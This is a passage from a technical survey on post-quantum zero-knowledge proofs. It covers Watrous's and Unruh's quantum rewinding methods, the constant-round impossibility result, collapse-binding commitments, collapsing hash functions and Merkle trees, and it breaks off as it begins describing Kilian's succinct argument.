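The simulator can undo a failed attempt only because it has learned nothing from the attempt except that it failed. If the simulator had also recorded the verifier's bit or part of its reply, it would have measured more than the first qubit, and the undo step would start from a state that is no longer Bad. The lemma therefore does not provide an extractor, because an extractor has to keep the answers from its earlier runs.

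Some zero-knowledge proofs need an extractor too. *Post-Quantum Zero Knowledge, Revisited* (Lombardi, Ma and Spooner, 2021) gives the example of the protocol by Goldreich and colleagues for proving that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its vertices and sends the result, and the prover says which graph it was. If the graphs were isomorphic, the prover could only guess. But a cheating verifier might send a graph whose origin it does not know and learn something from the reply, so the protocol makes the verifier first prove that it knows an isomorphism between its graph and one of the originals. The simulator has to extract that isomorphism by getting the verifier's answers to several challenges, and then leave the verifier's state as a single honest run would have left it.

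A simulator also has to remember an earlier run in Goldreich and Kahan's 1996 protocol for all of NP. The number of messages in this protocol stays constant as the chance of cheating is driven down. The verifier first commits to its entire challenge and reveals it only after the prover's first message. Classically, the simulator lets the verifier reveal the challenge, rewinds it to just after the commitment, and prepares a first message that fits that challenge. Chia, Chung and Yamakawa (2020), in *A Black-Box Approach to Post-Quantum Zero-Knowledge in Constant Rounds*, point out that Watrous's lemma doesn't seem to help here, since there are too many possible challenges for a guess to succeed often enough.

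### The constant-round impossibility

A black-box simulator can run the verifier, backwards as well as forwards in the quantum case, but doesn't use the verifier's program. Chia, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Post-Quantum Black-Box Zero-Knowledge in Constant Rounds*, proved that NP has no constant-round protocols with post-quantum black-box zero knowledge unless NP is contained in BQP, the class of problems that quantum computers can solve efficiently. Few researchers expect NP to be contained in BQP. The result covers arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power, as well as proofs.

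The proof extends a classical argument that Barak and Lindell published in 2002. Their verifier follows the protocol but continues after each message only with some small probability, and otherwise aborts. A simulator with a fixed time limit is very unlikely to get this verifier to continue twice from the same point of the conversation, so rewinding doesn't help. If the simulator could still produce accepting conversations for a false statement, a cheating prover could use it to convince an honest verifier in a live run, which soundness rules out. For a true statement, however, the simulator must produce accepting conversations about as often as a real prover would, and with a constant number of messages this happens with non-negligible probability. Running the simulator therefore reveals whether the statement is true, so the problem can be solved efficiently without the prover.

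This argument does not apply to classical protocols because the definition limits only the simulator's expected running time. The simulator can keep trying for longer against a verifier that often aborts, as long as its average running time stays low. Chia and colleagues showed that this strategy fails against a verifier that holds a control qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The verifier never aborts if the qubit is 0 and usually aborts if the qubit is 1.

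Suppose the aborting mode completes a conversation one time in a hundred. After a real conversation that ends in acceptance, the control qubit is in a state proportional to |0⟩ + 0.1|1⟩, and a Hadamard gate followed by a measurement gives 0 with probability 0.6. The simulator takes much longer in the aborting mode, so its running time reveals the mode and leaves the qubit in |0⟩ or |1⟩. The same test then gives 0 with probability 0.5, so the verifier can tell the simulation from a real conversation.

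A quantum simulator can also send the verifier a superposition of all possible messages, so a single query can involve an enormous number of replies. Chia and colleagues handle this by measuring only the few queries that end up in the final conversation. They answer the others as if the verifier always aborted, and the simulator can hardly detect the difference because the verifier aborts so often anyway.

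### Ways around the impossibility

Bitansky and Shmueli had already published a constant-round protocol for NP in 2020. Its simulator uses the verifier's actual program, so the impossibility does not apply. As Chia and colleagues describe it, the protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power, and it requires an encryption method that lets a quantum computer calculate on data without decrypting it. They write that there is no theoretical evidence for the security assumption behind the known constructions of such encryption.

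Chia, Chung and Yamakawa instead weakened the guarantee to ε-zero-knowledge, where ε measures accuracy and is not a prover's success probability. The simulator may take time polynomial in 1/ε, and an efficient test can distinguish its output from a real conversation with an advantage of at most ε. This weaker guarantee is still useful in practice. If a verifier can solve some puzzle with a noticeable probability p after talking to the prover, and solutions are easy to check, then an efficient algorithm can solve it with probability p/2 without ever talking to the prover.

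They achieved this for a slightly modified Goldreich–Kahan protocol, with two partial simulators. One works only if the verifier refuses to open its seal, and the other only if the verifier opens it. Picking one at random succeeds about half the time, whatever the verifier's state, so Watrous's lemma can combine them into a full simulator. The case where the verifier opens its seal is harder, because the simulator has to learn the sealed challenge. Chia and colleagues use the fact that opening the seal also changes the verifier's state in a real conversation, so the simulator is allowed to cause the same change. They split the verifier's state into a part that opens the seal with at least some threshold probability and a part that opens it less often. Extracting the challenge hardly disturbs the first part. It may damage the second, but that part rarely leads to an opened seal, so the damage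 has little effect on the case where the seal is opened. Lowering the threshold makes the simulation more accurate but slower.

In the 2021 paper, Chia and colleagues showed that even the weaker guarantee, black-box ε-zero-knowledge, is impossible for NP in three messages unless NP is contained in BQP. The same is true for any constant number of messages if the verifier sends only random strings. Five messages are enough under a standard assumption about lattice problems, and they left the case of four messages open.

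Lombardi and colleagues kept the black-box simulator and the negligible error but changed the definition of expected running time. In the impossibility proof, the running time acts as a measurement because anyone could observe when the simulator stops. Their simulator runs a computation U of variable length without measuring when it finishes, so the number of steps stays in superposition. After using the result, the simulator runs U backwards, which erases the record of the time. In a branch where U took t steps, undoing it also takes t steps, so the expected total is still polynomial.

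This is how they extract the verifier's secret in the graph non-isomorphism protocol:

1. Run the verifier's proof of knowledge on a superposition of all challenges, and measure only whether its answer is acceptable. If it is not, read the conversation and stop, since a real prover would stop there too.
2. If the answer is acceptable, run a procedure U that finds the isomorphism, and read only which of the two graphs the verifier used.
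3. Apply the inverse of U, and then read the conversation.

Because the two graphs are not isomorphic, the verifier's graph can have come from only one of them. The outcome in step 2 is therefore practically certain beforehand, and reading it barely disturbs the quantum state. U must find the isomorphism almost every time after an acceptable answer. Lombardi and colleagues achieve this by extending the state repair method of Chiesa and colleagues. The same approach works for a version of Feige and Shamir's four-message argument for NP, with stronger assumptions about the commitment scheme. A related simulator works for the Goldreich–Kahan protocol.

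These theorems are compatible with the impossibility result, which still holds for any simulator whose running time leaves a trace. Whether the new definition is the right one is partly a matter of judgement. In its favour, an ordinary quantum circuit of size polynomial in 1/ε can approximate any such computation to within ε, so the definition does not give simulators the power to break cryptographic assumptions. Classical simulators whose time limit holds only in expectation are in the same position, since they cannot be run within a fixed polynomial time with negligible error. The rules about undoing computations also matter, because, as Lombardi and colleagues note, a machine that could apply U, its inverse and then U again to the same workspace could carry out exponentially long computations.

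### Perfect zero knowledge from one-way permutations

Watrous's original lemma is still used where the number of rounds may grow. *Post-Quantum Perfect Zero-Knowledge Arguments for NP From Any One-Way Permutation* (Dupuis, Ligez and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Blum's protocol for showing that a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route along its edges that visits every vertex once. The prover seals a shuffled copy of the graph, then either opens all of it and reveals the shuffle, or opens only the edges of the cycle. The seals come from a commitment scheme that Naor, Ostrovsky, Venkatesan and Yung built in the 1990s from any one-way permutation, a one-to-one scrambling of strings that is easy to compute and hard to undo. A sealed 0 and a sealed 1 look exactly alike to the verifier, so the seals reveal nothing about the simulator's guess, and the simulation is perfect.

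The harder part was to show that a quantum sender can't open a seal both ways. In the scheme, the receiver asks a long series of yes-or-no questions about a secret string. Dupuis and colleagues show that anyone who could cheat could also undo the permutation. Their algorithm needs the cheater's answers to agree with a target string, and it rewinds the cheater when they don't. For a particular target, the chance of agreement may differ from 1/2, so Watrous's condition fails. But the chance is 1/2 on average over the targets that still fit the conversation, and a single reflection without a second check is accurate enough for most of the rounds. In the last few rounds the errors would become too large, so they use a variant of state repair.

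Their bound on a cheating prover's chance of success in one round of Blum's protocol is 14/15, compared with 1/2 for a classical prover. The bound comes from their method of getting answers to both challenges from one prover. At 14/15, they estimate the chance that both answers are valid as 1 − 4/15 − 2√(2/15), or about 0.003. They expect that a better analysis would lower the bound. With the current bound, it takes 201 rounds to bring the chance of cheating below one in a million, compared with 20 if the bound were 1/2.

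## Unruh's method for getting two answers from a quantum prover

Watrous's lemma does not let an extractor keep the prover's first response, so Unruh developed a different rewinding method for proofs of knowledge. It works for sigma protocols in which each pair of commitment and challenge has only one acceptable response.

### The definition of a quantum proof of knowledge

Unruh's extractor may run the prover forwards and backwards but has no other access to its memory. A protocol is a quantum proof of knowledge with knowledge error κ if one polynomial-time extractor works for every prover, every starting state and every statement. Whenever the verifier accepts with probability ε ≥ κ, the extractor must output a witness with probability at least

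(ε − κ)ᵈ / p,

where d is a positive constant and p is a polynomial in the length of the statement.

A classical extractor can keep trying until it succeeds, as Damgård's definition allows. A quantum extractor that fails may have destroyed the prover's starting state, in which case it cannot try again. It could use Watrous's lemma to undo the failure only if the chance of success were the same for every starting state, which is not generally true of extractors. Unruh therefore asks only for a reasonable chance of success in a single attempt.

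This is enough for proofs like the one about the underage Alice, in which any non-negligible chance of a forgery is a contradiction. An extractor needs a stronger guarantee when it is part of a simulator that must almost never fail, as in general protocols that let several parties compute something jointly. Unruh left this stronger kind of extraction open, and Lombardi and colleagues later achieved it for a broad class of sigma protocols. If the prover passes one initial test, their extractor finds a witness except with negligible probability.

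Extraction may also destroy the prover's state, which matters if the prover has to continue with a larger protocol. Unruh mentions protocols by Lunemann and Nielsen and by Hallgren, Smith and Song that avoid this problem but need considerably stronger assumptions.

A quantum proof of knowledge is not necessarily a classical one, because a quantum extractor can compute some witnesses, such as the factorisation of a large number, without any help from the prover.

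### Running the prover backwards

Unruh's extractor follows the classical two-run extractor, except that it runs the prover backwards instead of restoring a saved copy:

1. Run the prover until it sends its commitment, and measure the commitment.
2. Choose two random challenges, c and c′.
3. Give the prover c, run it until it responds, and measure the response.
4. Run the prover backwards to the point just after the commitment.
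5. Give the prover c′, run it forwards again and measure the second response.
6. If c and c′ differ and both transcripts are accepting, compute the witness by special soundness.

Because of the measurement in step 3, step 4 may not restore the state the prover had after the commitment, and the prover may no longer be able to answer c′. Measuring only one bit would disturb the state less, but one bit is not enough to compute a witness.

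Unruh resolved this conflict by observing that the damage depends on how much information the measurement reveals, which can be small even if the response is long. If the commitment and the challenge already determine the acceptable response, reading it reveals only that it is acceptable. Reading it still helps the extractor, which may have no efficient way to compute the response.

### The lemma on successive challenges

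The first part of the analysis considers only whether the responses are acceptable, not their content. For each challenge c, let P_c be the three-step test from the second section with c as the challenge. P_c is a projector, which keeps the part of the state that passes the test and removes the rest. The squared length of the remaining part is the probability of passing.

Suppose the prover passes a random challenge with probability ε. Chiesa and colleagues state the general form of Unruh's lemma, which is that the prover passes k random challenges in a row with probability at least ε^(2k−1). If the extractor resets a classical prover to the same saved state each time, the prover passes all k with probability εᵏ.

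For k = 2 the bound is ε³. To prove this, let |φ⟩ be the prover's state after the commitment, and let A be the average of the projectors P_c over all C challenges. Then ε = ⟨φ|A|φ⟩, the inner product of |φ⟩ with A|φ⟩.

1. In a suitable basis, A simply multiplies each amplitude of the state by a non-negative number. The squared amplitudes of |φ⟩ add up to 1, so ε is a weighted average of these numbers. The cube of such an average is at most the average of the cubes, which gives ε³ ≤ ⟨φ|A³|φ⟩.
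2. Replace the middle A in A³ by the average of the projectors. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so ⟨φ|A P_c′ A|φ⟩ is the squared length of the vector P_c′A|φ⟩. Hence ⟨φ|A³|φ⟩ is the average of these squared lengths over all c′.
3. Each vector P_c′A|φ⟩ is itself the average over all c of the vectors P_c′P_c|φ⟩. The squared length of an average of vectors is at most the average of their squared lengths. So ⟨φ|A³|φ⟩ is at most the average, over all c and c′, of the squared length of P_c′P_c|φ⟩.

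That last average is the probability that the prover passes c and then c′, so this probability is at least ε³.

The exponent 2k − 1 cannot be lowered in general. The prover that wears out under questioning passes its first challenge with probability ε and, after each success, passes a new challenge with probability ε². It therefore passes k different challenges in a row with probability exactly ε^(2k−1).

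### Strict soundness and reading the response

The lemma describes a prover whose responses nobody reads, but the extractor needs those responses. The four-vertex graphs from the first section show how reading them can do damage. To answer challenge 1, the prover must send a permutation that turns G₁ into H. The permutation τ, which sends the vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 2, 3, 4 and 1, does this, and so does the permutation that sends them to 1, 4, 3 and 2. Both work because G₁ is a path, which has the same shape when reversed.

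Suppose a prover's memory holds an equal superposition of these two permutations. On challenge 1, it sends the permutation. On challenge 0, it measures whether its memory is still in that superposition, and sends a stored correct answer only if it is. This prover passes either challenge with certainty, and the yes-or-no test never disturbs its memory. But if the extractor reads the response to challenge 1, only one of the two permutations remains in the memory, and the prover then passes challenge 0 with probability 1/2.

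If the superposition contains M acceptable permutations, the probability of getting the second answer is 1/M. A graph made of ten separate paths of different lengths, each with at least two vertices, has 1,024 symmetries, because each path can be reversed independently. The second answer would appear in about one run in a thousand, although the lemma's bound for this prover is 1. The example is artificial, since the prover stores a correct answer throughout, but it shows that the lemma alone does not justify reading the responses.

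Unruh therefore added a condition called strict soundness, under which the verifier accepts at most one response for each commitment and challenge. A successful yes-or-no test then leaves the message register holding one definite string, so reading it does not disturb the prover's memory any further. If the test fails, reading the response may do further damage, but the extractor has already failed. So the lemma's bound also applies to an extractor that reads the responses.

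### The extraction probability

The extractor needs two different challenges, and two random ones coincide with probability 1/C. A prover that has just passed a challenge passes the same one again with certainty, so coinciding challenges account for exactly ε/C of the probability of passing twice. Subtracting this from ε³ gives a lower bound on the probability that the extractor obtains a witness:

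ε(ε² − 1/C).

The bound is positive only if ε is greater than 1/√C, so Unruh's proof gives a knowledge error of 1/√C, compared with 1/C in the classical case. The formula also holds when the prover's chance of answering varies between commitments and ε is the average, because uneven success only helps the extractor.

The table compares this bound for C = 100 with the two classical bounds by Attema from the first section, which are ε(ε − 1/C) for an extractor limited to two runs and ε − 1/C for one that keeps asking after a first acceptable answer.

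| ε | Quantum prover, Unruh's extractor | Classical prover, two runs | Classical prover, repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.245 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.038 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

At ε = 0.1, Unruh's bound guarantees nothing, although his extractor might still succeed against particular provers. The classical extractors still work at this value. Chiesa and colleagues later closed most of this gap with an extractor that works whenever ε exceeds 1/C by some fixed percentage. It needs to know ε in advance, and it finds a witness with probability proportional to ε.

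With C = 2, the knowledge error is 1/√2, or about 0.71, for a quantum prover and 1/2 for a classical one. Unruh shows that repeating a protocol n times in sequence reduces a knowledge error of κ to κⁿ, as it does classically. Getting the error below one in a million therefore takes 40 rounds, compared with 20 against a classical prover. In a later revision of the paper, Unruh improved the bound for protocols with two challenges.

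When C is very large, the extraction probability is close to ε³. For a prover that succeeds one time in a hundred, that probability is about one in a million, compared with one in ten thousand for the classical two-run extractor.

### Why the method stops at a few transcripts

Some protocols need more than two transcripts to yield a witness, and the bound ε^(2k−1) shrinks quickly as the number of transcripts k grows. For ε = 0.5, it is 0.125 for two transcripts, 0.03 for three, 0.002 for five and about two in a million for ten. A classical extractor would collect ten acceptable answers from the same prover in about 20 runs. Even for a prover that succeeds nine times in ten, the bound for a hundred transcripts is below one in a billion.

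Chiesa and colleagues conclude that the lemma is useful only if k is constant. They studied succinct arguments, which are proofs much shorter than the witness. Since each response contains only a small part of the information the extractor needs, k must grow with the length of the full proof, and the lemma's bound becomes negligible. Part of the loss comes from counting only unbroken runs of successes, but the example of the prover that wears out shows that continuing after a failure does not always help.

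### Sealing the response in advance

Many sigma protocols lack strict soundness. In the graph isomorphism protocol, the number of acceptable responses to a challenge equals the number of symmetries of the graph for that challenge, counting the one that leaves every vertex in place. The protocol therefore has strict soundness only for graphs with no other symmetry, though it still has special soundness for the rest.

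Blum's protocol for Hamiltonian cycles can also allow several acceptable responses to a challenge, because several shuffles may produce the same graph and the graph may contain several cycles. Unruh changed the protocol so that the prover also seals the shuffle and the cycle in its first message. The seals use a strictly binding commitment scheme, in which a seal determines both the value inside it and the information that opens it. The prover then has only one acceptable response to each challenge.

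The modified protocol has a knowledge error of 1/√2 per round and can be proved zero-knowledge with Watrous's method. Because the Hamiltonian cycle problem is NP-complete, this gives zero-knowledge quantum proofs of knowledge for all of NP. The seals require one-to-one functions that are easy to compute but that even a quantum computer cannot invert. Unruh knew of no candidates in 2012, but his later revision of the paper includes some.

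The same change would work for graph isomorphism. Along with H, the prover would send two seals, one containing τ and the other τ∘π, and open the one the challenge asks for. However, the protocol would no longer have perfect zero knowledge. A strictly binding seal determines its content, so a verifier with unlimited computing power could work out both permutations and combine them to get π.

In *A signature scheme constructed from zero knowledge argument of knowledge*, Ng, Wong and colleagues (2025) use sealing for subgraph isomorphism, the problem of finding a copy of one graph inside another. Their protocol generalises Blum's, and the prover also seals the shuffled isomorphism at the start. This gives the protocol a computational version of strict soundness, which is enough to build their signature scheme.

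Lombardi and colleagues apply the idea to the witness. If a sigma protocol runs in many parallel copies, each copy may be consistent with a different witness, so reading an extracted witness can disturb the prover. In their protocol, the prover first seals its witness and proves that the sealed witness is valid. The extractor then recovers the sealed witness, and no efficient test can detect that it was read.

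### What is known about the graph isomorphism protocol

Watrous proved that the original protocol is zero-knowledge against quantum verifiers, whether or not the graphs have symmetries. Unruh's theorem shows that it is also a quantum proof of knowledge when the graphs have no symmetries, because strict soundness holds in that case.

Unruh's paper left open whether the graph isomorphism protocol is a proof of knowledge against quantum provers when the graphs have symmetries. Ambainis and colleagues later showed, in a setting with specially built black boxes, that sigma protocols in general need some condition like strict soundness. They noted that the graph isomorphism protocol could still be a proof of knowledge, since their result concerns sigma protocols as a class.

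The closest later result is by Lombardi and colleagues, who analysed the parallel variant that the verifier uses in the graph non-isomorphism protocol. They found that the extractor can safely read the responses to only one of the two values of each challenge bit, and proved that this is enough for extraction in that setting. But the simulator there only has to learn which of the two graphs the verifier used, so the result leaves open whether the original protocol is a quantum proof of knowledge of the isomorphism itself when the graphs have symmetries.

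## Collapsing commitments and hash functions

Unruh used strictly binding commitments to get strict soundness. Such a commitment must be at least as long as its message, and it cannot hide the message from someone with unlimited computing power. A commitment that is shorter, or that hides its message even from such a person, must be consistent with several messages, so its security depends on the sender being unable to find a second opening.

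The natural definition of binding is that no efficient party can produce a seal together with valid openings to two different messages. This is enough against a classical sender. Suppose a sender learns which bit to reveal only after sealing, and can open the seal to 0 with probability 0.9 and to 1 with probability 0.8. Someone who saves the sender's state after sealing, asks for 0, restores the state and asks for 1 will get both openings with probability at least 0.7, which violates the definition.

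A quantum sender may be able to open a commitment to any message it chooses after committing. Opening it may use up the sender's state, so the sender never holds two openings. Ambainis and colleagues used specially built black boxes to show that a scheme can satisfy the definition of binding and still fail in this way. Unruh, in *Collapse-binding quantum commitments without random oracles*, calls the definition "basically meaningless" against quantum senders.

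### Collapse-binding commitments

Unruh proposed a replacement in 2016. If a seal has only one possible content, a sender that holds the opening in a quantum register holds one definite message, and measuring the message changes nothing. If a seal fits several messages, no definition can forbid superpositions of them. The sender can prepare a superposition of all messages, run the sealing procedure on it and measure only the resulting seal, which leaves a superposition of the messages that fit. Unruh therefore required only that an efficient sender cannot tell whether someone has measured the message. The definition uses a game:

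1. The adversary sends a seal, which is an ordinary string, and two quantum registers, one for the message and one for the opening information. It may keep other registers that are entangled with these.
2. The challenger measures only whether the two registers hold a valid opening of the seal.
3. If they do, the challenger tosses a coin and either measures the message or leaves it alone.
4. The challenger returns the registers, and the adversary guesses what the challenger did.

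The scheme is collapse-binding if no efficient quantum adversary guesses correctly with probability more than negligibly above 1/2.

To see what a successful guess would require, suppose exactly two openings fit the seal, x₀ and x₁, which contain different messages, and the adversary submits (|x₀⟩ + |x₁⟩)/√2. When the registers come back, it applies a Hadamard gate to every qubit and measures a string d. The number of positions where d has a 1 and x₀ and x₁ differ is always even if the challenger did not measure the message, but even only half the time if it did. The adversary can count these positions only if it knows where x₀ and x₁ differ, and it could then turn one opening into the other. This test therefore requires two openings at once. The definition rules out all other efficient tests as well.

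Collapse-binding also rules out a sender that commits first and chooses the bit later. Suppose a sender learns which bit to reveal only after committing, and let p₀ and p₁ be its probabilities of opening the commitment to 0 and to 1. Unruh proved that if the scheme is collapse-binding, p₀ + p₁ can exceed 1 only negligibly. His rewinding lemma does not give this result, because reading the first opening includes reading the opening information, and the definition covers only the reading of the message.

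Instead, the adversary runs both cases in superposition. It prepares a qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, uses it as the request to the sender, and submits the qubit and the sender's opening to the challenger. It then runs the sender backwards and tests whether the qubit is still in its original state. Let δ be the average of p₀ and p₁. The opening is valid and the final test succeeds with probability δ/2 if the challenger measured the qubit, and with probability at least δ² if it did not. When p₀ + p₁ = 1.2, these are 0.30 and at least 0.36, so the adversary could detect the measurement.

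### Reading a response unnoticed

A prover that commits to its responses in advance can use a collapse-binding scheme instead of the strictly binding one. The extractor works as before, except that it measures only the response, not the opening information.

Suppose that measuring the first response noticeably lowered the prover's chance of answering a second challenge. An adversary could then win the game with this prover. It would run the prover on the first challenge, submit the response to the challenger, run the prover backwards and send it the second challenge. If the second answer was unacceptable, the adversary would guess that the challenger had measured the response. These steps are efficient, so such a prover would break the scheme. Unruh's bound of ε(ε² − 1/C) on the probability of extraction therefore still holds, apart from a negligible loss.

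When the prover held a superposition of two permutations, the extractor's reading of the first answer cut the chance of a second from 1 to 1/2. Strict soundness rules out such a superposition. A collapse-binding seal may fit both permutations, but an efficient prover cannot hold them in a superposition whose loss it would detect. Reading the response may change the prover's state a great deal, as long as no efficient computation, including the rest of the prover's program, behaves noticeably differently afterwards.

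The guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power, so the protocol is an argument of knowledge rather than a proof. In return, the seals can hide the unopened responses even from a verifier with unlimited computing power. The prover must still seal one response per challenge, so the number of challenges must stay small, and reaching a negligible knowledge error takes many rounds.

### Collapsing hash functions

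A hash function turns a long string into a short one. The simplest way to commit to a message m is to choose a random string u and send the hash of m followed by u. This commitment is collapse-binding only if the hash function H is collapsing. In the game that defines collapsing, the adversary sends a hash value h and a register holding a superposition of inputs that all hash to h, then tries to tell whether the challenger measured the register.

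An injective function, which gives different outputs for different inputs, is always collapsing. For example, only one string gives 0011 when reversed, so a register of inputs with that output holds one definite string. But an injective function cannot shorten its input.

Every collapsing function is collision-resistant, meaning that no efficient party can find two inputs with the same output. The function that keeps the last three bits of a four-bit string, for example, maps both 0011 and 1011 to 011. An adversary can submit (|0011⟩ + |1011⟩)/√2 and then test whether the register is still in that state. The test always succeeds if the challenger left the register alone, and succeeds half the time if the challenger measured it. The same attack works whenever the adversary can find a collision.

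Collision resistance does not imply collapsing in general. Shmueli and Zhandry (2025) constructed a counterexample in *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations*, under strong assumptions about program obfuscation. Cao and Xue found in *The Gap Is Sensitive to Size of Preimages* that quantum collision resistance does imply collapsing if the number of inputs that share an output is bounded.

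A commitment scheme is statistically binding if, except with negligible probability, each commitment can be opened to only one message. Such schemes are collapse-binding, because measuring the message has only one possible outcome. This would no longer hold if the challenger also measured the opening information. As Lombardi and colleagues point out, any scheme would fail that stronger definition if its opening included an extra bit that the receiver ignores. The sender could put that bit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and check later whether the state had changed. They show that the ordinary definition is enough in several settings that had seemed to need the stronger one.

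### Lossy functions and learning with errors

To build a collapsing function that shortens its input, Unruh starts from lossy functions. A lossy function has a public key that is either injective, meaning different inputs always give different outputs, or lossy, meaning the function has far fewer outputs than inputs. No efficient party can tell the two kinds of key apart.

With an injective key, the function is collapsing. It must also be collapsing with a lossy key, because otherwise anyone could tell the two kinds of key apart by playing the game and checking whether the adversary detects the measurement.

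This does not yet give a useful hash function, because the outputs may be longer than the inputs even though few of them occur. Unruh therefore applies a second function, under which any two different strings collide only with the probability expected by chance. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 bits, a lossy key allows at most 2²⁵⁰ outputs, and the second function produces 600 bits. There are fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰ pairs of outputs, and each pair collides with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, so the chance of any collision is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The second function is therefore almost certainly injective on the strings it receives.

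Applying one collapsing function after another gives a collapsing function, because the challenger could measure the intermediate value and then the original input, both without being noticed. The combined function, which shortens 1,000 bits to 600, is therefore collapsing. The construction can shorten the input only if a lossy key removes more than half of the input's bits of information.

Lossy functions can be built assuming that learning with errors is hard. The problem is to find a secret list of numbers from many linear equations, modulo some number q, whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would solve the equations. The function's key is an encrypted matrix, and evaluating the function multiplies the input by this matrix without decrypting it. If the hidden matrix preserves the input, the key is injective. If the matrix is all zeros,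 the result depends on the input only through the small errors, and the key is lossy. Telling the two kinds of key apart would require breaking the encryption.

Unruh also states the assumption in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in d dimensions. It is enough to assume that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve two standard problems about short lattice vectors, even to within a factor of roughly dᶜ, for some c above 5. The threshold of 5 comes from the need to remove more than half of the information. Removing three quarters, as in the example, needs c above 8, which is a stronger assumption.

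The key is also useful because, for a fixed function without one, some short program has a collision written into it, even if nobody knows which program that is. Unruh therefore has everyone use the same random public key. Alternatively, the receiver of the seal can choose the key, which requires one extra message.

### Why a Merkle tree inherits the property

A Merkle tree reduces a long list of blocks to a single hash value. With four blocks, the prover computes a = H(x₁x₂) and b = H(x₃x₄), and then the root, H(ab). To open the third block, it sends x₃, x₄ and a. The verifier computes b and checks that H(ab) equals the root.

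Suppose a prover holds a superposition of valid openings of the third block. Every opening in it gives a pair ab that hashes to the root. Because H is collapsing, we can measure ab without the prover being able to detect it. To do this, we compute the pair into a separate register, measure it and reverse the computation. Now b is a definite string, and x₃x₄ is a superposition of inputs that hash to b, so the prover can't detect a measurement of x₃x₄ either. After both measurements, the whole opening has a definite value.

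For a tree with 2²⁰ blocks, about a million, the argument takes 20 steps. The prover's advantage in noticing is therefore at most 20 times the largest advantage that an efficient adversary has against H, which is negligible if the advantage against H is negligible.

Unruh used the same argument for the Merkle–Damgård construction, which hashes a long message by processing its blocks in a chain. Because messages can have different lengths, measuring one block by block could reveal its length. Unruh avoids this by padding the messages so that no padded message is the ending of another. At each step, the blocks already measured determine whether the message is complete, so the next measurement reveals nothing new about its length.

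### Collapsing protocols

A whole protocol can also be collapsing. Chiesa and colleagues consider protocols in which the verifier sends only random strings. Such a protocol is collapsing if, for any final challenge, an efficient prover that holds a superposition of accepting responses cannot tell whether someone has measured the response. For collapsing protocols, Unruh's lemma lets an extractor record k accepting transcripts with probability at least ε^(2k−1), minus a negligible amount.

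Sigma protocols with strict soundness are collapsing, because each commitment and challenge has at most one accepting response, so measuring it does not disturb the prover's state. Kilian's succinct argument, in which the prover opens parts of a long proof from a Merkle tree, is collapsing if its hash function is. The original graph isomorphism protocol is not always collapsing. For example, when G₁ is the four-vertex path, an efficient prover can prepare a superposition of two accepting permutations and later check whether it is intact.

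### Assumptions and necessity

Collision resistance alone is not enough, but so far the collapsing property has not been much harder to obtain. *New Constructions of Collapsing Hashes* (Zhandry, 2022) shows how to build a collapsing function from a collision-resistant one that need not itself be collapsing. The original function must resist quantum attacks and satisfy a regularity condition called semi-regularity. Collapsing functions also follow from a version of learning parity with noise (a relative of learning with errors that uses single bits) in which errors are very rare. Shmueli and Zhandry report that essentially every post-quantum assumption known to give ordinary binding also gives collapse-binding.

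*On the Necessity of Collapsing for Post-Quantum and Quantum Commitments*, by Dall'Agnol and Spooner, shows that no property weaker than collapse-binding is enough for all protocols, although a particular protocol may need less. It describes a protocol in which one party seals values and later opens some of them. This protocol is secure against quantum attacks exactly when the commitment scheme is collapse-binding.

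Their proof turns an adversary that detects a measurement into a sender that can change its choice after sealing. Huang and Vaikuntanathan (2026) outline how this works in *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme*. Suppose the sender can test whether a register is in the state (|x₀⟩ + |x₁⟩)/√2, where x₀ begins with 0 and x₁ with 1. After sealing, the sender measures the first bit and gets, say, 0.

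- If the request is for 0, it already has x₀.
- If the request is for 1, it applies the test. Either outcome leaves x₀ and x₁ in equal superposition, and measuring then gives x₁ half the time.

The sender meets a random request with probability 3/4, so p₀ + p₁ is 1.5. With a weaker test, the gain is smaller, and the sender must combine many seals to succeed almost every time. If each attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time, reducing the chance of failure to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes on the order of 10,000 seals.

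Measuring a committed quantum message would damage it even when the sender is honest, so *Commitments to Quantum States* (Gunn, Ju and colleagues, 2022) uses a different test for binding. The challenger either returns the opening unchanged or first replaces the committed message with a blank one. The scheme is binding if the sender cannot tell which happened. Gunn, Ju and colleagues show that this definition generalises Unruh's.

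### Hash functions in common use

Nobody has proved that SHA-2 or SHA-3, the two standard families of hash functions, are collapsing. Unruh conjectured that SHA-3 is, because a completely random function is collapsing even if the adversary can query it in superposition. If the function has n-bit outputs and the adversary makes q queries, its advantage is at most on the order of √(q³/2ⁿ). With 256-bit outputs and 2⁶⁰ queries, this bound is about 2⁻³⁸. *A Quantum Approach For Reducing Communications in Classical Secure Computations* (2023) cites the result on random functions as good evidence for SHA-3, but notes that constructions proved secure with a random function do not always remain secure with a real one.

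Unruh's theorem shows that SHA-2, which uses the Merkle–Damgård construction, is collapsing if the compression function that processes each block is collapsing. *A Review of Quantum and Hybrid Quantum / Classical Blockchain Protocols* (2019) cites this theorem and concludes that SHA-2 is collapsing, but it does not show that the compression function is. SHA-3 uses the sponge construction, which mixes the input into an internal state block by block and then reads the output from that state. The same review reports that Czajkowski and colleagues proved that this construction is collapsing under certain conditions.

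## Measuring and repairing the prover's state in succinct arguments

If a protocol is collapsing, no efficient computation can detect that an extractor has read the prover's responses. Unruh's lemma still guarantees only a few responses, but an extractor for a succinct argument needs many. In 2021, Chiesa and colleagues found a way to question a quantum prover any number of times. They applied it to Kilian's 1992 protocol, the standard construction of a succinct argument.

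### Kilian's protocol

The protocol starts from a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), which is written so that a verifier can check it by reading a few randomly chosen positions. If the statement is false, every possible string fails this check with high probability. A PCP is too long to send, so the prover commits to it with a Merkle tree and opens only the positions that the verifier wants to read:

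1. The verifier picks a hash function and sends it to the prover.
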